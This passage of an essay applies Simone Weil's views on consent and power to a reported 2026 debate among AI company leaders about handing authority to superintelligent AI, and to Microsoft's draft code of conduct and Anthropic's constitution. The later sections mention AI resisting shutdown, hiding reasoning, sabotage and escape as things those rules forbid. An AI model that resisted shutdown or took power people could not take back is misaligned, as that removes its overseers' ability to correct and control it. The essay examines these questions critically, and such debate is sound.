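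People's consent to someone who knows much more than they do also counts for more when they can withdraw it. A patient knows much less than her surgeon, but she can ask another surgeon before the operation and change her mind until it begins. If one superintelligence supplied a city's news and advice as well as its medicine, people couldn't get a second opinion. Their agreement to permanent rule would then count for very little, though their agreement to something small and reversible might still count for a good deal.

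### The handover dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the companies building the most capable AI argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios, reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They make the benevolent ruler's argument that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the statistics show they are safer.

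The comparison proves less than they think, because neither the car nor a law against human drivers lets a machine decide where anyone ought to go. Passengers tell the car where to go and can take a bus tomorrow, so using it is compatible with Weil's ethic. A law against human drivers would have to be justified by harm to other people, and voters would have to be able to repeal it, as with the city's rule about staying at home.

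Mills also describes an Anthropic product slide from several years earlier, which came to light in litigation and summarized the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Weil would have called this a false god, and a further problem is that someone would own it.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued from Genesis that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

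Weil would agree that there should be no handover, but she would distrust Moore's reason, which assumes that human beings are the rightful commanders of everything else. She would also be an awkward ally for Wang and Altman. She valued free choice because people could give it up for love of God, and most people who want to keep control of their lives don't want it so that they can give it up.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he thought speed could not justify. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control without changing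 what they built. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Suleyman agreed with him.

Amodei's statement is close to Weil's position because it would hold even if the machine governed well. He differs from her about what makes power legitimate, and his view is the better one. He relies on democratic processes, while Weil wanted to abolish the parties through which voters can refuse.

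He is less convincing in distinguishing between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction works for the drug. But in a 2024 essay, which Mills recalls, he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is governing, even if the systems derive their standards from human values, as he suggested they could. Elsewhere he has said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

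People might also vote to hand power to a superintelligence. Weil would let them choose a ruler, but only if they kept a real possibility of refusing it later. A permanent handover would take that possibility away from them and their children. Even a temporary one could become permanent by accident. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then keep the legal right to dismiss the machine but not know how to manage without it.

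### Microsoft's draft and Anthropic's constitution

Two companies have written down how they want their models to behave. One of them, Microsoft, published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide the company's models from 2027. It bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) adds that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

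Weil would approve of much of this. A model that fails at a task rather than break a rule leaves some of its power unused, and one that shows its reasoning makes it easier for people to object. But Reece (2026) quotes the draft's premise that "people matter more than AI", and Suleyman promises to keep humans "at the centre of the picture". Weil asked everyone to give up their place at the centre. If a machine ever turned out to have an inner life, she would want people to look at it before deciding how much it mattered. Human control also leaves open which humans are in control, since a model that accepts shutdown by its owner may still do whatever its owner wants done to everyone else.

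*Claude's constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January and uses in training, sets out the values the company wants its models to have. It gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, but it allows a model to refuse an order it finds seriously wrong, even one from Anthropic, provided the model doesn't lie, sabotage or try to escape. The model should also respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself, and avoid influencing people in ways it would not be comfortable disclosing.

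One passage in the constitution is very close to Weil's 1943 essay on justice. The passage says that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate. It asks the model to refuse as one of those "many hands" might. The constitution tries to preserve such refusals when machines do the work.

Anthropic also faces the problem of consent, as the stronger party. It wrote the document mainly for Claude and hopes Claude will agree with it. But it recognises that training on the document shapes that agreement, so it doesn't treat the agreement as strong evidence that the document is right. It also acknowledges that Claude doesn't consent to its role as a human worker would and can't quit. Weil would credit the company with noticing the missing consent, since she thought the powerful hardly ever do, but she would ask why the work goes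 on without it.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks for restraint largely because training is imperfect and people can't yet verify a model's values, and it expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows. It is wary of giving AI power that people could never take back, and would rather not decide now whether to do so. Weil's reason for restraint would not weaken as trust grew, so a machine that everyone had good reason to trust would still have to ask rather than command.
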